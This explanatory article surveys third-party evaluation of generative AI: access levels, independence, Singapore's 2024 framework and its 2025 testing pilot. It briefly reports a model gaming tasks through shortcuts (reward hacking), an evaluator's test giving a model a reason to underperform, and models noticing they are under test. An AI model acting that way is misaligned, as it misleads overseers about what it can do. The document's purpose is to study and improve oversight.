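# Third-party evaluation of generative AI models: who evaluates, and with what access

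## What third-party evaluation is and why it is asked for

Third-party evaluation of generative AI is the testing or assessment of a model by an organisation that neither built it nor deploys it. Generative models, which are used in chatbots, image generators and coding agents, produce new text, pictures or code from an input. A deployer uses such a model in a product or service for others, as a bank does when it runs its customer helpline on a model licensed from another company. Developers test their own models before release, and many publish the results. Governments, customers and, more recently, developers themselves also want outside organisations to test the models.

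People who ask for third-party evaluation want quite different things. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published in September 2026 by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil-liberties organisation in Washington, sorted the proposals then in circulation. Some people want independent audits of particular uses of AI. Others want a market of private assessors, often called "independent verification organisations", who would certify models against stated requirements. There are also plans for a single testing body, for a government office that approves models before release, and for outside assessors who work inside AI companies.

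### How evaluators test a model

The cheapest tool is the benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Anyone can run the same benchmark on two models and compare the scores. But if the questions have leaked onto the internet, the model may have memorised the answers during training, a problem evaluators call contamination. Good models also eventually get nearly everything right, and the benchmark is then saturated and no longer tells them apart. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, the publicly described biology benchmarks all saturated quickly, including those designed to capture practical laboratory skill.

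Red teaming means attacking a model to make it misbehave. In *Assessing AI* (2025), Miranda Bogen of CDT points out that people use the term for two rather different exercises. One looks for harms that nobody had foreseen, which calls for a broad mix of testers who are free to choose their own approach. The other checks whether a particular safeguard holds, which a few specialists following a strict protocol will probably do better. An organisation that hasn't decided which it wants may design an exercise that does neither.

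Other tests check for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model could give real help to someone planning a cyberattack or a biological weapon. For these, the evaluator needs to draw out the model's best performance. This is called elicitation, and it has become harder to do well. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) explains that evaluators used to type a question and grade the reply, whereas current models use tools and work through long tasks. The score therefore also depends on the "harness", meaning the prompts, tools, memory and retry rules around the model, and on how many tokens (the chunks of text a model processes) the model is allowed to use. When the UK's AI Security Institute raised the limit in one set of hacking tests from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still climbing at the top of the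 range, so such a score is a lower bound on what the model can do.

Scores can also be too high. METR, a non-profit evaluator, estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by the time a human would need. It first estimated about 13 hours for GPT-5.4. Human reviewers then found that the model had succeeded at some tasks by exploiting shortcuts in them, which is known as reward hacking. Excluding those successes lowered the estimate to about 6 hours.

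Evaluators must also decide whether to test the model with its safeguards on or off. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues for doing both. Testing without safeguards measures how dangerous the underlying model is, and testing with them measures whether they work. A good score with safeguards on does not show what would happen if someone bypassed them.

### Evaluation, verification, audit, assurance, accreditation

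People use these words interchangeably, which Bogen says leads to mismatched expectations about what a given exercise can deliver. The international standard *Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC, 2020) sets out the definitions older industries have settled on, and these carry over to AI fairly well.

Testing determines a characteristic of something by a set procedure, and it doesn't require a pass mark. For example, a test might count how many of 200 virology questions a model answers correctly. Most of what AI researchers call evaluation is testing. Verification confirms that a claim is true. If a company states that it ran the virology test on the version it released, someone checks the records. An audit measures the company or its product against requirements set beforehand, such as a law or the company's own safety policy. AI auditors usually need non-public information, since an outsider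 can't tell from a chatbot's answers whether the company held the review meeting that its policy requires.

Assurance is the wider activity of giving other people justified confidence in a system, and it includes all of the above as well as certificates. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted over 524 companies in the British AI assurance market, which was worth about £1.01 billion in 2024, though third-party firms made up a relatively small part of it.

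Accreditation is an authority's recognition that a tester or auditor is competent, impartial and consistent for a stated scope of work. It does not endorse the models they evaluate, which may still get poor results. In 2025 the UK government concluded that its market was not mature enough to benefit fully from accreditation, because the standards that accreditors would apply were still few and narrow. Singapore has been keener on accreditation, and its 2024 framework anticipated accredited testers.

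### Who the outsider can be

Under the strict ISO/IEC definition, a third-party assessor must be independent of the provider and have no interest as a user. An outside consultant who works under the provider's control is still doing first-party assessment. Regulators who act for consumers can count as second parties, because they represent users. Writers on AI use the term more loosely and generally treat a government institute as a third party.

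Four kinds of third parties currently evaluate generative AI models. One kind is commercial firms, which sell evaluation as a service. The British Standards Institution offers to test algorithms and datasets, and the consultancy Accenture is one of Anthropic's evaluators. These firms can bring staff and established procedures, but their customer is often the company being evaluated.

Non-profit evaluators such as METR and Transluce specialise in the most capable models. Many assessor organisations are small, and Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that this could make them directly financially dependent on the companies they assess.

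Government institutes have public money and no product to sell. The largest is the UK's AI Security Institute. According to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, it has built one of the biggest safety evaluation teams in the world since November 2023, to inform governments about what frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) can do. Its expertise partly answers a complaint in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) that regulators can order an evaluation but rarely know how to design one. But expertise alone does not give the institute the power to order companies to do things.

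Finally, some researchers test models uninvited, through ordinary accounts. The company neither chooses them nor sets their questions, so they are highly independent. But Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third Party AI Research*, which reviewed the policies of seven major AI companies, notes that a company can restrict the accounts these researchers depend on and block the requests they need to make. Researchers may also face legal claims for breach of contract or copyright, which the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration listed as one of three access risks in its 2024 *AI System Access for Researchers and Other Third Parties*. These risks have led to frequent calls for a "safe harbour", a promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith.

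### Three kinds of access

How much an evaluator learns depends heavily on the access the developer gives them. Suppose an evaluator describes a failed attempt to grow a dangerous virus and asks the model what went wrong, to find out whether it knows enough to fix the problem.

Under black-box access, the evaluator can only send inputs and read outputs. If the model declines to answer a question, the refusal is evidence about its safeguards but reveals almost nothing about its knowledge. The evaluator might then reword the question a hundred times. If one version gets through, the evaluator has found a weakness in the safeguards and can grade the answer. If none does, either the model lacks the knowledge or the evaluator hasn't found the right wording. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) makes the general point that there are far too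 many possible inputs to search, so the result depends on which ones the evaluator thinks of.

Grey-box access adds some information or controls. The developer might supply a helpful-only model, a version trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. This version answers the question, so a virologist can mark the answer right or wrong. If the developer also shares the reasoning trace, which the model writes before it replies, the evaluator may see a correct diagnosis that the final text leaves out. With access to the probabilities behind each word, the evaluator could find that a wrong answer was only slightly more probable than the right one.

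White-box access lets an evaluator examine the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training, and the activity inside the model as it works. The evaluator can look there for signs that the model has identified the question as a test. They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further, and ask the question again. If a little extra training brings out the right answer, the knowledge was probably already in the model, and someone who stole the weights could bring it out too.

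Writers differ on where black-box access ends and grey-box access begins. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classes access to helpful-only models and reasoning traces as black-box, because the evaluator still sees no internals. Readers therefore learn little from the label "black-box" on a published result unless the evaluator lists what access they had.

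Casper and colleagues add a category called outside-the-box access, which covers documents and data. In the virus example, it would help an evaluator to know whether the developer had removed virology papers from the training data, and what the developer's own staff found when they asked the model the same thing.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, a 2024 discussion of evidence in AI auditing, treats black-box testing as the indispensable minimum because querying the finished system gives evidence of how it behaves in practice. Members of the public will use the version that refuses some requests, so that version has to be tested.

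### The arguments for an outsider

The most common argument for third-party evaluation is that developers have a conflict of interest when they evaluate their own models. A developer that finds a serious fault may have to delay a product, and it also writes the report. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* likens this to a company auditing its own accounts or a drug firm approving its own drugs. Rumman Chowdhury, the chief executive of Humane Intelligence, complained in a keynote recorded in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves".

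Hiring an outsider does not automatically make an evaluation independent. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), a review, cites research on early audits in which the developer picked the "external" assessor, paid for the work, set its scope and could sometimes veto unfavorable findings. Some of those audits would hardly count as third-party under the ISO/IEC test. Casper and colleagues describe how companies then shop around for lenient auditors, and auditors compete by being lenient. Experiments with pollution auditors have measured how much the method of payment matters.

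Evaluators are aware of this problem. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum signed by more than 100 people, says that AI companies should not own or govern their evaluators, have other significant business with them, or make payment depend on the findings. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that some evaluators have also been attacked for their closeness to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk.

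NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* warns that a company under pressure to show its internal evaluations to outsiders may examine itself less rigorously. That would be a loss, because the company's staff see the model most closely, and their candid self-criticism is valuable even if nobody else should accept it without checking. Outside evaluation therefore makes most sense as an addition to the developer's own.

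Another argument for third-party evaluation is that developers can't publish everything they know. Outsiders usually learn about developers' testing from public reports, which are incomplete. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) examines three of the most detailed reports from spring 2025 to identify which parts of the method the developers stated and which they left out. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it withholds some relevant information because it would help attackers and some because it is commercially sensitive. An evaluator who has seen that information can publish a reasoned conclusion without disclosing the information itself.

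This works if the evaluator actually sees the material. In one case that Charnock and colleagues cite, OpenAI gave METR an attestation that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. This provided some assurance, but METR still had to take the company's word. Developers can also know too little about the evaluator's methods. After an early METR audit, Anthropic said it could have helped METR find more worrying behaviour had it known more about METR's approach, since most of the skill in getting the best out of a model is inside AI companies. Casper and colleagues think auditors should be able to ask for that kind of help, but warn that giving a developer too much say in the audit undermines it.

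Buyers also complain that developers test their models in different ways, so a hospital choosing between two models learns little from their scores. *Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem* proposes that companies send each new model to an outside body at least a week before launch, and that this body run the tests and commit to publishing the results. If a company wanted to use its own test harness, the outside body would report that score beside the standard one.

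However, comparability comes from a shared method, which outside evaluators don't yet have. Two evaluators using different harnesses will get different results, just as two developers do. OpenAI points out that a standard harness can understate the capability of a model that does better with tools suited to it. One number will not serve both the hospital, which wants the standard figure, and a government worried about cyberattacks, which wants the figure from the strongest setup a capable attacker would use.

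The least disputed argument for third-party evaluation is that different experts find different faults. Even the developers' own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), lists extra expertise as something outside assessments can provide. The early external audits of GPT-4 show why evaluators with different interests are needed. They concentrated on risk-related capabilities, and Casper and colleagues found no sign of outside work on subjects such as misinformation and demographic representation.

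The obstacle to third-party evaluation is a shortage of capable evaluators. Ziosi and colleagues find that the ability to run rigorous external evaluations is concentrated in a handful of well-resourced organisations. If the same few groups test every model, they will look for the same few faults. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Scientific American, September 2026) that an audit team needs an expert to match every role on the development team. Very few evaluators could afford to hire a team like that.

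### The objections

Many critics doubt that the science of evaluation is ready, and Ziosi and colleagues identify several problems that support this doubt. Capability tests measure what a model can do, not the harm it will cause. Small changes in wording can change the results, and tests on a single model reveal little about how many models and people interact. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, had already concluded in *Under the radar?* (2024) that evaluations alone could not establish that a model was safe.

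Evaluation is harder when models notice the test, because good behaviour is weaker evidence if the model thinks it is being watched. OpenAI reports that the evaluator Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 a reason to fail on purpose by letting it understand that high scores might block its release. The model answered correctly anyway, which was reassuring. But in 52% of the samples from that test, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs in the reasoning traces that the model suspected an alignment evaluation, and it found none in the comparison samples.

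The usual reply is that developers rely on the same immature science, so its weakness is no reason to leave the testing to them. That seems right, but it only justifies using outside evaluators and doesn't improve the tests. A better reply is that a success in testing is stronger evidence than a failure. A model that genuinely completes a dangerous task has the capability, whatever the weaknesses of the method, while a model that fails may have had a poor evaluator. Outside testing is therefore much better at identifying dangerous capabilities than at ruling them out, and evaluators can say so in their reports. METR's correction from 13 hours to 6 was useful because readers could see both figures and the reason for the change.

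Security is the developers' main worry. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators with deeper access could leak trade secrets, work out a model's size and design from its word probabilities, or misuse a helpful-only version themselves. An evaluator who works with several companies may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. They propose temporary accounts, logs of every action, document rooms on the company's premises and confidentiality agreements, all borrowed from industries that have faced this problem before. Evaluators can also run many deep tests through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers.

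These measures probably address most of the risk, but they take staff time. Some of the more sophisticated technical solutions are still awkward to use. Secure enclaves, which are sealed computing environments where neither side sees the other's secrets, need everyone online at once. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues for protecting evaluators' secrets as well as developers', because a developer who obtains the test questions can train the model on them, deliberately or by accident, and invalidate the test.

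The last objection is that a weak audit may be worse than none. CDT warns that a badly designed audit system could miss the most consequential risks, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites New York City's 2021 law on hiring tools, which requires audits that appear to have been too narrow to change what employers do. Casper and colleagues use the term "cosmetic compliance" for cases where a company complies superficially to get a certificate.

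One sensible defence against this is to end every evaluation with a public statement of its boundaries, overall result and limitations, as *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) would require. A reader could then see that a clean result covered, say, only English-language questions about chemistry. Another is to make auditors legally liable for false assurance, a possibility NTIA raised, which would give them a reason to write the limitations carefully.

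Those fixes don't address a more radical version of the objection. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* argues that the whole arrangement puts the burden of proof on the wrong party, because companies carry on unless an outsider shows that a particular model is dangerous, when they ought to show that it is safe. This is a fair description of voluntary testing, but a government that approved models before release could use the same tests and put the burden on the developer. The developer would struggle to meet it, though, because the tests are poor at showing that a model is safe.

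When testing is voluntary, much depends on how companies respond to adverse findings. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026), by Stephen Casper and three co-authors, covers 1,120 findings from 449 outside reports on frontier models. Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for a significant risk, and for 154 of those (86%) the researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. Governments did little better, with some documented policy response to 40 of 211 adverse findings and binding action in just one case. The company figure surely overstates the neglect, since the study counted a fix only if the company announced it and tied it to the finding, and companies may fix things without saying so. But an unannounced fix doesn't help a buyer or regulator who needs to know whether the fault is still there. After comparing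 AI with food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, Casper and his co-authors concluded that outside evaluation would do more with similar formal procedures for responding to a finding, fixing the fault and checking the fix.

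## Singapore's 2024 framework: common tests and accredited testers

On 30 May 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and the AI Verify Foundation published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI*, which includes a one-page plan for third-party testing. Testers would start with the benchmarks that developers already use, and accredited firms would eventually test to international standards. IMDA is a government agency that regulates and promotes Singapore's digital economy. The Foundation is its not-for-profit subsidiary and builds AI testing tools with companies and open-source programmers.

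Testing and assurance is one of nine "dimensions" in the framework. The others are accountability, data, trusted development and deployment, incident reporting, security, content provenance (showing where a picture or text came from), safety research, and AI for the public good. The framework is guidance, so a company that ignores it breaks no law. *An Exploration of AI Evaluation Regimes in Singapore and Worldwide (Part 1)*, by four lawyers at the Singapore firm Allen & Gledhill (Lai, Lim and colleagues, 2024), described the country's whole approach to AI governance as advisory and non-binding. The law firm Linklaters did see hints of future binding rules, mainly in the passages about telling the government more about high-risk models and reporting severe incidents.

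In 2022 Singapore launched AI Verify, a toolkit companies could use to assess their own systems, but it couldn't handle generative models. In June 2023 IMDA and the technology company Aicadium made a first case for outside evaluation of these models in a discussion paper, the AI Verify Foundation's *Generative AI*. They observed that each developer was using its own benchmarks, and hoped that AI testing might eventually become as thorough as the testing and monitoring of drugs. A catalogue of tests followed in October 2023, and a draft framework on 16 January 2024.

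### The plan for outside testing

The AI Verify Foundation and IMDA justify outside testing by pointing to finance and healthcare, where independent checks are routine. In finance, a company prepares its own accounts, and an outside auditor examines them and gives an opinion. Third-party AI testing is "complementary" in much the same way, because developers still test their own models and the outside tester gives other people a reason to believe the results.

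Companies usually pay for audits to comply with regulations. The Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI notes that more of them were also starting to use audits to win users' trust. Singapore had no law requiring AI audits, so companies there had only the second reason to pay for one.

A financial auditor also has an agreed standard to check the accounts against, a recognised qualification, and access to the company's records. In 2024 an AI tester could not count on having any of these. IMDA and the Foundation proposed ways to supply the standard and the qualification, under the headings "How to Test" and "Who to Test", but did not propose a right to see the developer's records.

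"How to Test" describes a gradual process. In the near term, outsiders would run "the same set of benchmarks and evaluation used by developers themselves", such as Stanford's Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM), a university project that puts many models through the same tests. Next would come common benchmarks and methods, with shared software so that testers don't have to rebuild the set-up for every model. Once an area of testing had matured, standards organisations such as ISO/IEC and the engineers' body IEEE could formalise the methods. The order is sensible, because a standard written too early would lock in tests not yet shown to be good. But the plan has no dates and no criteria for deciding when an area is mature.

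"Who to Test", which is even shorter, says that testers should be independent, that industry bodies and governments should help build a pool of qualified ones, and that an accreditation mechanism could "eventually" vouch for their independence and competence. The Foundation has since announced such a mechanism, which GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* describes. The section notes that many audit and professional services firms are "understandably" keen to enter this business. Their interest makes it more urgent to define independence, which the section doesn't do. Nothing in it prevents a large consultancy from helping a bank build a chatbot and then offering to test it.

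### The 2023 catalogue of tests

Testers could already draw on the AI Verify Foundation's *Cataloguing LLM Evaluations* (2023), which surveyed the available tests for large language models (LLMs), the text-producing models behind chatbots. It sorted the tests into five categories: general capabilities, performance in fields such as law and medicine, safety and trustworthiness, extreme risks, and undesirable uses such as disinformation. It also recommended testing every LLM on five baseline attributes before release, whatever its purpose.

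| Attribute | What the tester looks for | A recommended test |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Whether the model copes with unexpected or hostile inputs | DecodingTrust |
| Factuality | Whether its answers are true | TruthfulQA |
| Bias | Stereotypes and unequal treatment of groups | Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ) |
| Toxicity generation | Hateful, abusive or violent text | RealToxicityPrompts |
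| Data governance | Whether it repeats private or copyrighted training data | A set of emails from the company Enron |

The Foundation arrived at these five by taking the principles in its older AI Verify toolkit and removing those that didn't fit. It dropped explainability because nobody could reliably say why an LLM produced a given answer. It dropped reproducibility, meaning that the same input gives the same output, because LLMs vary their answers, which is desirable in a creative-writing tool. It also dropped human oversight and security because they concern the organisation more than the model.

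Reproducibility reappears in a note in the final 2024 framework. The note suggests robustness and fairness as the starting scope for third-party tests, with reproducibility and data governance as possible additions. It does not explain how a tester should assess reproducibility in a model that is meant to vary its answers.

The AI Verify Foundation acknowledged weaknesses in its list. Most of the datasets were in English, although Singapore has four official languages, and the usual ideas of toxicity and bias were Western. The foundation found no existing tests for several extreme risks, including deception and help with dangerous science, so a tester could follow the baseline exactly without assessing them. It told developers of frontier models to go beyond the baseline using the newest tools available. It also warned that its recommendations were not an endorsement of the tests' reliability,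 since it had chosen the tests for being comprehensive, easy to run and scalable.

### What a rerun adds

TruthfulQA is a good case for considering whether it is worth paying an outsider to repeat a developer's tests, because by 2023 Meta had used it on Llama 2, OpenAI on GPT-4 and Anthropic on Claude 2.

The most obvious benefit of outside testing is a check on developers' honesty. A developer might run a benchmark several times and publish the best score, or leave out a test that went badly. An outsider with no stake in the result is less likely to do either.

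Comparable results are probably the bigger gain. The three companies ran TruthfulQA separately, so a single tester using the same procedure on all three models would give buyers a fairer ranking. The tester could also fill gaps, for example by running BBQ, which Anthropic used to test Claude 2 for stereotypes, on models whose developers had chosen a different test.

Suppose, though, that the developer reported 82% and the outsider gets 76%. The developer may have exaggerated, or the outsider may have worded the instructions differently or tested a later version of the model. Some of the gap may also be chance. To tell these explanations apart, the outsider needs the developer's exact prompts, settings and model version. Without them, the discrepancy is little more than a reason to ask questions.

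Agreement between the two scores can also mislead, because both parties may be making the same mistake. The AI Verify Foundation gives the example of a test, built mostly from film critics' reviews, of whether a model can recognise the emotional tone of a text. Critics don't write like the general public, so the score is a poor guide to how the model would read a customer's complaint, and a second tester would get the same score. Contamination would also inflate both scores. Examining the training data could reveal contamination, but developers rarely disclose what the data contains.

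The Enron test checks whether a model will reveal personal details from a collection of the company's emails. The test only works if those emails were in the model's training data, which the tester usually can't find out. The Foundation accepted an assumption from earlier research that they probably were. If they weren't, a model could get a perfect result just because it wasn't trained on them.

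A rerun can also inherit faults from the scoring if an outside tester reuses the developer's grading model. Many testers use one language model to grade another, and the catalogue cites earlier research that found this 22 times cheaper and 129 times faster than using people. Such graders may give higher scores to longer answers, answers in a certain position on a list, or answers they wrote themselves.

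The main limitation of a rerun is that it covers only the questions the developer chose to ask. Red teaming is better at finding the unexpected, but it is expensive and depends heavily on the team's skill. The AI Verify Foundation and IMDA planned for outsiders to repeat developers' tests in the near term, although they write elsewhere in the framework that benchmarking and red teaming, as practised in 2024, "fall far short" of a robust assessment of a model's safety.

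That is still defensible as a first step. Reruns are cheap, need only black-box access, and would give new testing firms some practice. They are a reasonable way to check a developer's published scores, but they don't work well for finding out whether a model is safe.

### Food labels and reports to government

Rerunning a test depends on what the developer discloses, which the framework covers under "trusted development and deployment". The AI Verify Foundation and IMDA want developers to publish standard information about each model, similar to a food label. The seven suggested entries are the data used, the training infrastructure, evaluation results, safety measures, known risks and limitations, intended use, and the protection of user data.

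For evaluation results, the label would give an "overview of evaluations done and key results". An overview might help a hospital choose a model, but it would not give a tester enough detail to repeat an evaluation. The suggested entry also does not include who ran the tests. That omission seems like a missed opportunity, because the label was an obvious place to tell readers which scores an outsider had confirmed.

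The framework allows developers to withhold detail to protect proprietary information and to stop bad actors from gaming the system. For models with national security or societal implications, it calls for "greater transparency to government" and leaves policymakers to define the risk threshold for extra oversight. The public therefore gets a summary, while the government may get much more. Neither passage mentions third-party testers, who need the detail to do their work.

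The framework also proposes a baseline set of "required" safety tests, drawn up in consultation with policymakers. Industries could add their own requirements, such as strict accuracy thresholds for medical diagnosis. Although the baseline tests are called "required", the framework is voluntary guidance and does not specify who would require them.

### The consultation

The public could comment on the draft until 15 March 2024. The published list of respondents includes AI developers such as Google, Meta and OpenAI, the evaluator Apollo Research, and the accounting firms KPMG and Ernst & Young, which could expect to sell testing services.

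In *Proposed Model Governance Framework for Generative AI* (2024), the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA) supported the plan for common standards and called independence critical. It said accountants already had a suitable standard, ISAE 3000, which covers assurance work other than audits and reviews of past financial information and is open to non-accountants. ACCA acknowledged that accountants would need help from specialists. For example, an assurance provider may need an expert to judge whether someone could have poisoned a model's training data, and ISAE 3000 has rules for checking that expert's work.

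ACCA's best point was that the draft didn't cover what to test, only how to test and who should do it. A bank's helpline might combine one company's model, another's cloud service, the bank's own documents, and staff who take over difficult calls. If nobody settles in advance which parts the tester will examine, the bank may think it has bought an assessment of the whole helpline when the tester has looked only at the model.

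In its *Comments on Public Consultation on Proposed Model Governance Framework for Generative AI* (2024), the software trade group BSA, a member of the AI Verify Foundation, opposed any requirement for third-party testing. It argued that the technical standards were too immature and that outside tests would put trade secrets at risk. It preferred testing by employees independent of the team that built the system, which it thought would probably find more of the risks. That may well be true, but customers would have no way to check what the employees found.

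The Computer & Communications Industry Association, another trade group, worried about cost. CCIA (2024) asked for a definition of testing that went beyond red teaming, and wanted any mandatory red teaming limited to frontier models. In making the first request, CCIA partly misread the draft, which already discussed benchmarks alongside red teaming and relied on them for its near-term plan. CCIA was more persuasive when it asked the government to name the specific harms that developers should test for. It said that most technology firms don't employ biologists or chemists, whereas government departments probably do, and that a search for vaguely defined harms is unlikely to succeed.

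The testing page changed very little between the January draft, archived by AGORA as *Proposed Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* (2024), and the final text. The draft defined "How to Test" as finding a reliable and consistent method, and the final text adds "specifying the scope of testing to complement internal testing". It also adds a sentence saying there is room to standardise that scope later, and attaches the note about robustness and fairness to that sentence. The paragraph on independence and accreditation is nearly identical.

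These additions seem to respond to ACCA's question about scope and BSA's request for internal testing, but the AI Verify Foundation says only that the feedback was "instructive", so the resemblance may be a coincidence. The additions cover only part of ACCA's question. They list robustness and fairness as qualities to measure, but don't specify which systems, processes and people the tester should include, which ACCA had also asked.

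The final text also adds shared resources for testers, such as written good practice for red teams, and suggests that developers of advanced models might disclose more than the standard label covers. CCIA had asked the drafters to remove their references to the EU's AI Act and proposed AI Liability Directive, but the final text kept both.

### What the plan leaves open

The AI Verify Foundation and IMDA called the framework a first step and promised implementation guidelines. The testing page does not cover access, payment, publication or failure, so the guidelines would need to address them.

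The final text, unlike the draft, mentions "access to models" as a resource for government-backed safety research institutes, but it includes no equivalent for testing firms. In practice, access depended on what each developer was willing to offer. Lai and colleagues report that Anthropic had let IMDA use some of its models for red teaming work, as part of a testing "sandbox" that Singapore opened in October 2023. A small testing firm would have much less bargaining power than a government agency. It could run the baseline benchmarks through an ordinary account, but it would need the developer's agreement to test a helpful-only version or see any training data.

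The framework doesn't discuss payment either, but it presents outside testing as something companies adopt to show they can be trusted, so the company would presumably choose and pay the tester. Accreditation can exclude incompetent firms and forbid some conflicts of interest, but it doesn't stop a company from picking the most lenient accredited firm.

It is odd that the framework doesn't address publication, because it has a sensible procedure for faults that volunteers find. Under incident reporting, it recommends that AI developers copy the software industry. An independent researcher reports a weakness privately, the company gets a fixed time to repair it (typically 90 days), and the company then publishes the weakness and credits the researcher. No such procedure covers a firm that the company has hired, so whether anyone else learned of a weakness that firm found would depend on its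 contract.

A failed test has no set consequences. Apart from the suggestion about medical accuracy, the framework contains no pass marks, so it is unclear what counts as failing. The company has no duty to fix the fault, repeat the test or warn its users. A Singaporean developer with a bad result could release the model anyway and leave the test off the label. The comparison with healthcare is weakest here, since a drug regulator can block a product whose trials go badly.

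## Singapore's testing pilot and its first accredited firms

In February 2025, nine months after publishing the framework, the AI Verify Foundation and IMDA began trying third-party testing on real products. Their Global AI Assurance Pilot paired 17 organisations that had built or deployed generative AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. The AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) describes applications from about ten industries, such as an airport's chatbot, a bank's email writer and an anti-money-laundering assistant. About half of the organisations came from Singapore and the rest from eight other places, including France, Taiwan and the United States.

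An application qualified if it used at least one language model (or a similar model that also handles images or sound) and was live or intended to go live. The tester had to be a different organisation from the builder and the deployer, and had to test the whole application, not just the underlying model. Singapore's AI Safety Institute explains in *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* that a model that tops a leaderboard may still fail once a company connects it to the company's documents and filters.

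Some deployers and testers paired up on their own, and the Foundation matched the rest. Each deployer decided which risks mattered most. The Foundation and IMDA did not ask to see the test results, so the pilot produced good evidence about how to test applications but very little about the quality of the 17 applications tested.

### What the firms tested

Deployers worried most often about inaccurate, incomplete or inconsistent output, which was a concern in 15 of the 17 cases. Unsafe content and breaches of existing rules, such as those on giving investment advice, each came up in nine.

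Only five cases used off-the-shelf benchmarks. This fits poorly with the 2024 plan, in which outsiders would start by rerunning the developers' own benchmarks. Benchmarks worked for general risks such as toxic content or insecure code, but no public benchmark contains the correct answers to questions about one bank's internal documents. Testers mostly had to write their own questions, and participants in 13 cases said that finding or making suitable test data was a problem.

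Guardrails AI and PRISM Eval tested Changi Airport's chatbot. Guardrails AI invented a set of typical users and generated large numbers of unusual but innocent requests from them, while PRISM Eval attacked the chatbot with thousands of hostile requests. The airport also wanted to know how often the chatbot refused questions it should have answered. Testing only for harmful content would miss this fault, because a chatbot that refuses every question produces no harmful content.

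At least 13 cases used human reviewers to mark the answers and at least 13 used a language model, often both together. The testers found that the language models needed careful instructions and a lot of checking against human marks.

### What the testers could see

Ten testers used their own testing platforms. These were difficult to install inside the deployer's network in the time available, so the testers needed either outside access to the application or anonymised inputs, outputs and logs from the deployer. At least two deployers gave the tester access to a staging environment, a private copy of the system used for trials.

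In five cases, confidentiality, privacy or security rules hindered testing. Across the pilot, such rules limited testers' access to test data, to system prompts (the standing instructions a deployer gives the model) and sometimes to the application itself. In four cases, testers couldn't follow the application's intermediate steps closely enough to find where a fault arose. Advai, which tested Checkmate's scam-checking service by attacking it, improved its attacks once it knew how each step of the system handed over to the next.

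This is black-box or grey-box access at the application level. A deployer that licenses a model from another company can't offer white-box access, because it doesn't have the weights.

Many pairs spent 50 to 100 hours in total over two to four weeks. Deciding what to test took up much of that time, so most testers ran only a few hundred test cases. That many cases is enough to find common faults. If an application goes wrong in 1% of answers, 300 random cases have a 95% chance of including at least one failure. If it goes wrong in 0.1% of answers, the chance drops to 26%.

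For each type of risk, it takes about 92,000 random prompts to be 99.99% sure of catching a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time. In the pilot report, Safeer Mohiuddin of Guardrails AI puts the number at about 10,000, but that many prompts give just a 63% chance of seeing such a failure. Only two testers, PRISM Eval and Verify AI, ran tens or hundreds of thousands of tests.

### Context and human experts

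IMDA's *Singapore Unveils Insights from World's First Technical Testing of Real World Applications* (2025) highlights the finding that risks often depend on context, including industry, culture and language. Fourtitude, which makes a customer-service chatbot for Malaysian public bodies and utilities, worried about offending local religious and racial sensitivities, while MIND Interview, which screens job candidates, worried about bias.

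Context also affects the choice of metric. Many testers measure "faithfulness", meaning how well an answer fits its source documents. One version checks that the documents support the answer, and another checks only that they don't contradict it. An invented detail that the documents don't mention would fail the first check but pass the second. A subject expert has to decide which version the application needs.

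The Foundation concluded that subject experts were critical at every stage. They narrow down the risks, choose metrics, write or label the test data, check the automated judges and interpret the results. It also found that organisations accept this in theory but badly underestimate how much of the experts' time it takes. This weakens the case for cheap, standardised outside testing. A testing firm can reuse its software for the next client, but it needs a doctor to help test a hospital's system and a compliance officer to help test a bank's, and these experts will usually be the client's own staff.

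### The hospital that wanted fewer human checks

Changi General Hospital, a large public hospital, had an application that read colonoscopy and tissue reports, extracted eight key facts such as the number and size of polyps, and recommended follow-up for the patient. The recommendation had to follow American medical guidelines. The application used a version of Anthropic's Claude through a government platform. The hospital hoped to use it widely without a person checking every summary, but doubted that its existing automated score was reliable enough for that.

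According to the AI Verify Foundation's *CGH x Softserve* (2025), the consultancy SoftServe tested the application on about 100 anonymised past reports, for which the hospital's staff and medical experts supplied the correct answers. SoftServe also turned the guidelines into code, so that a program could work out the right recommendation from any set of facts. The partners designed five tests.

| Test | What it compares | What it can reveal |
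|---|---|---|
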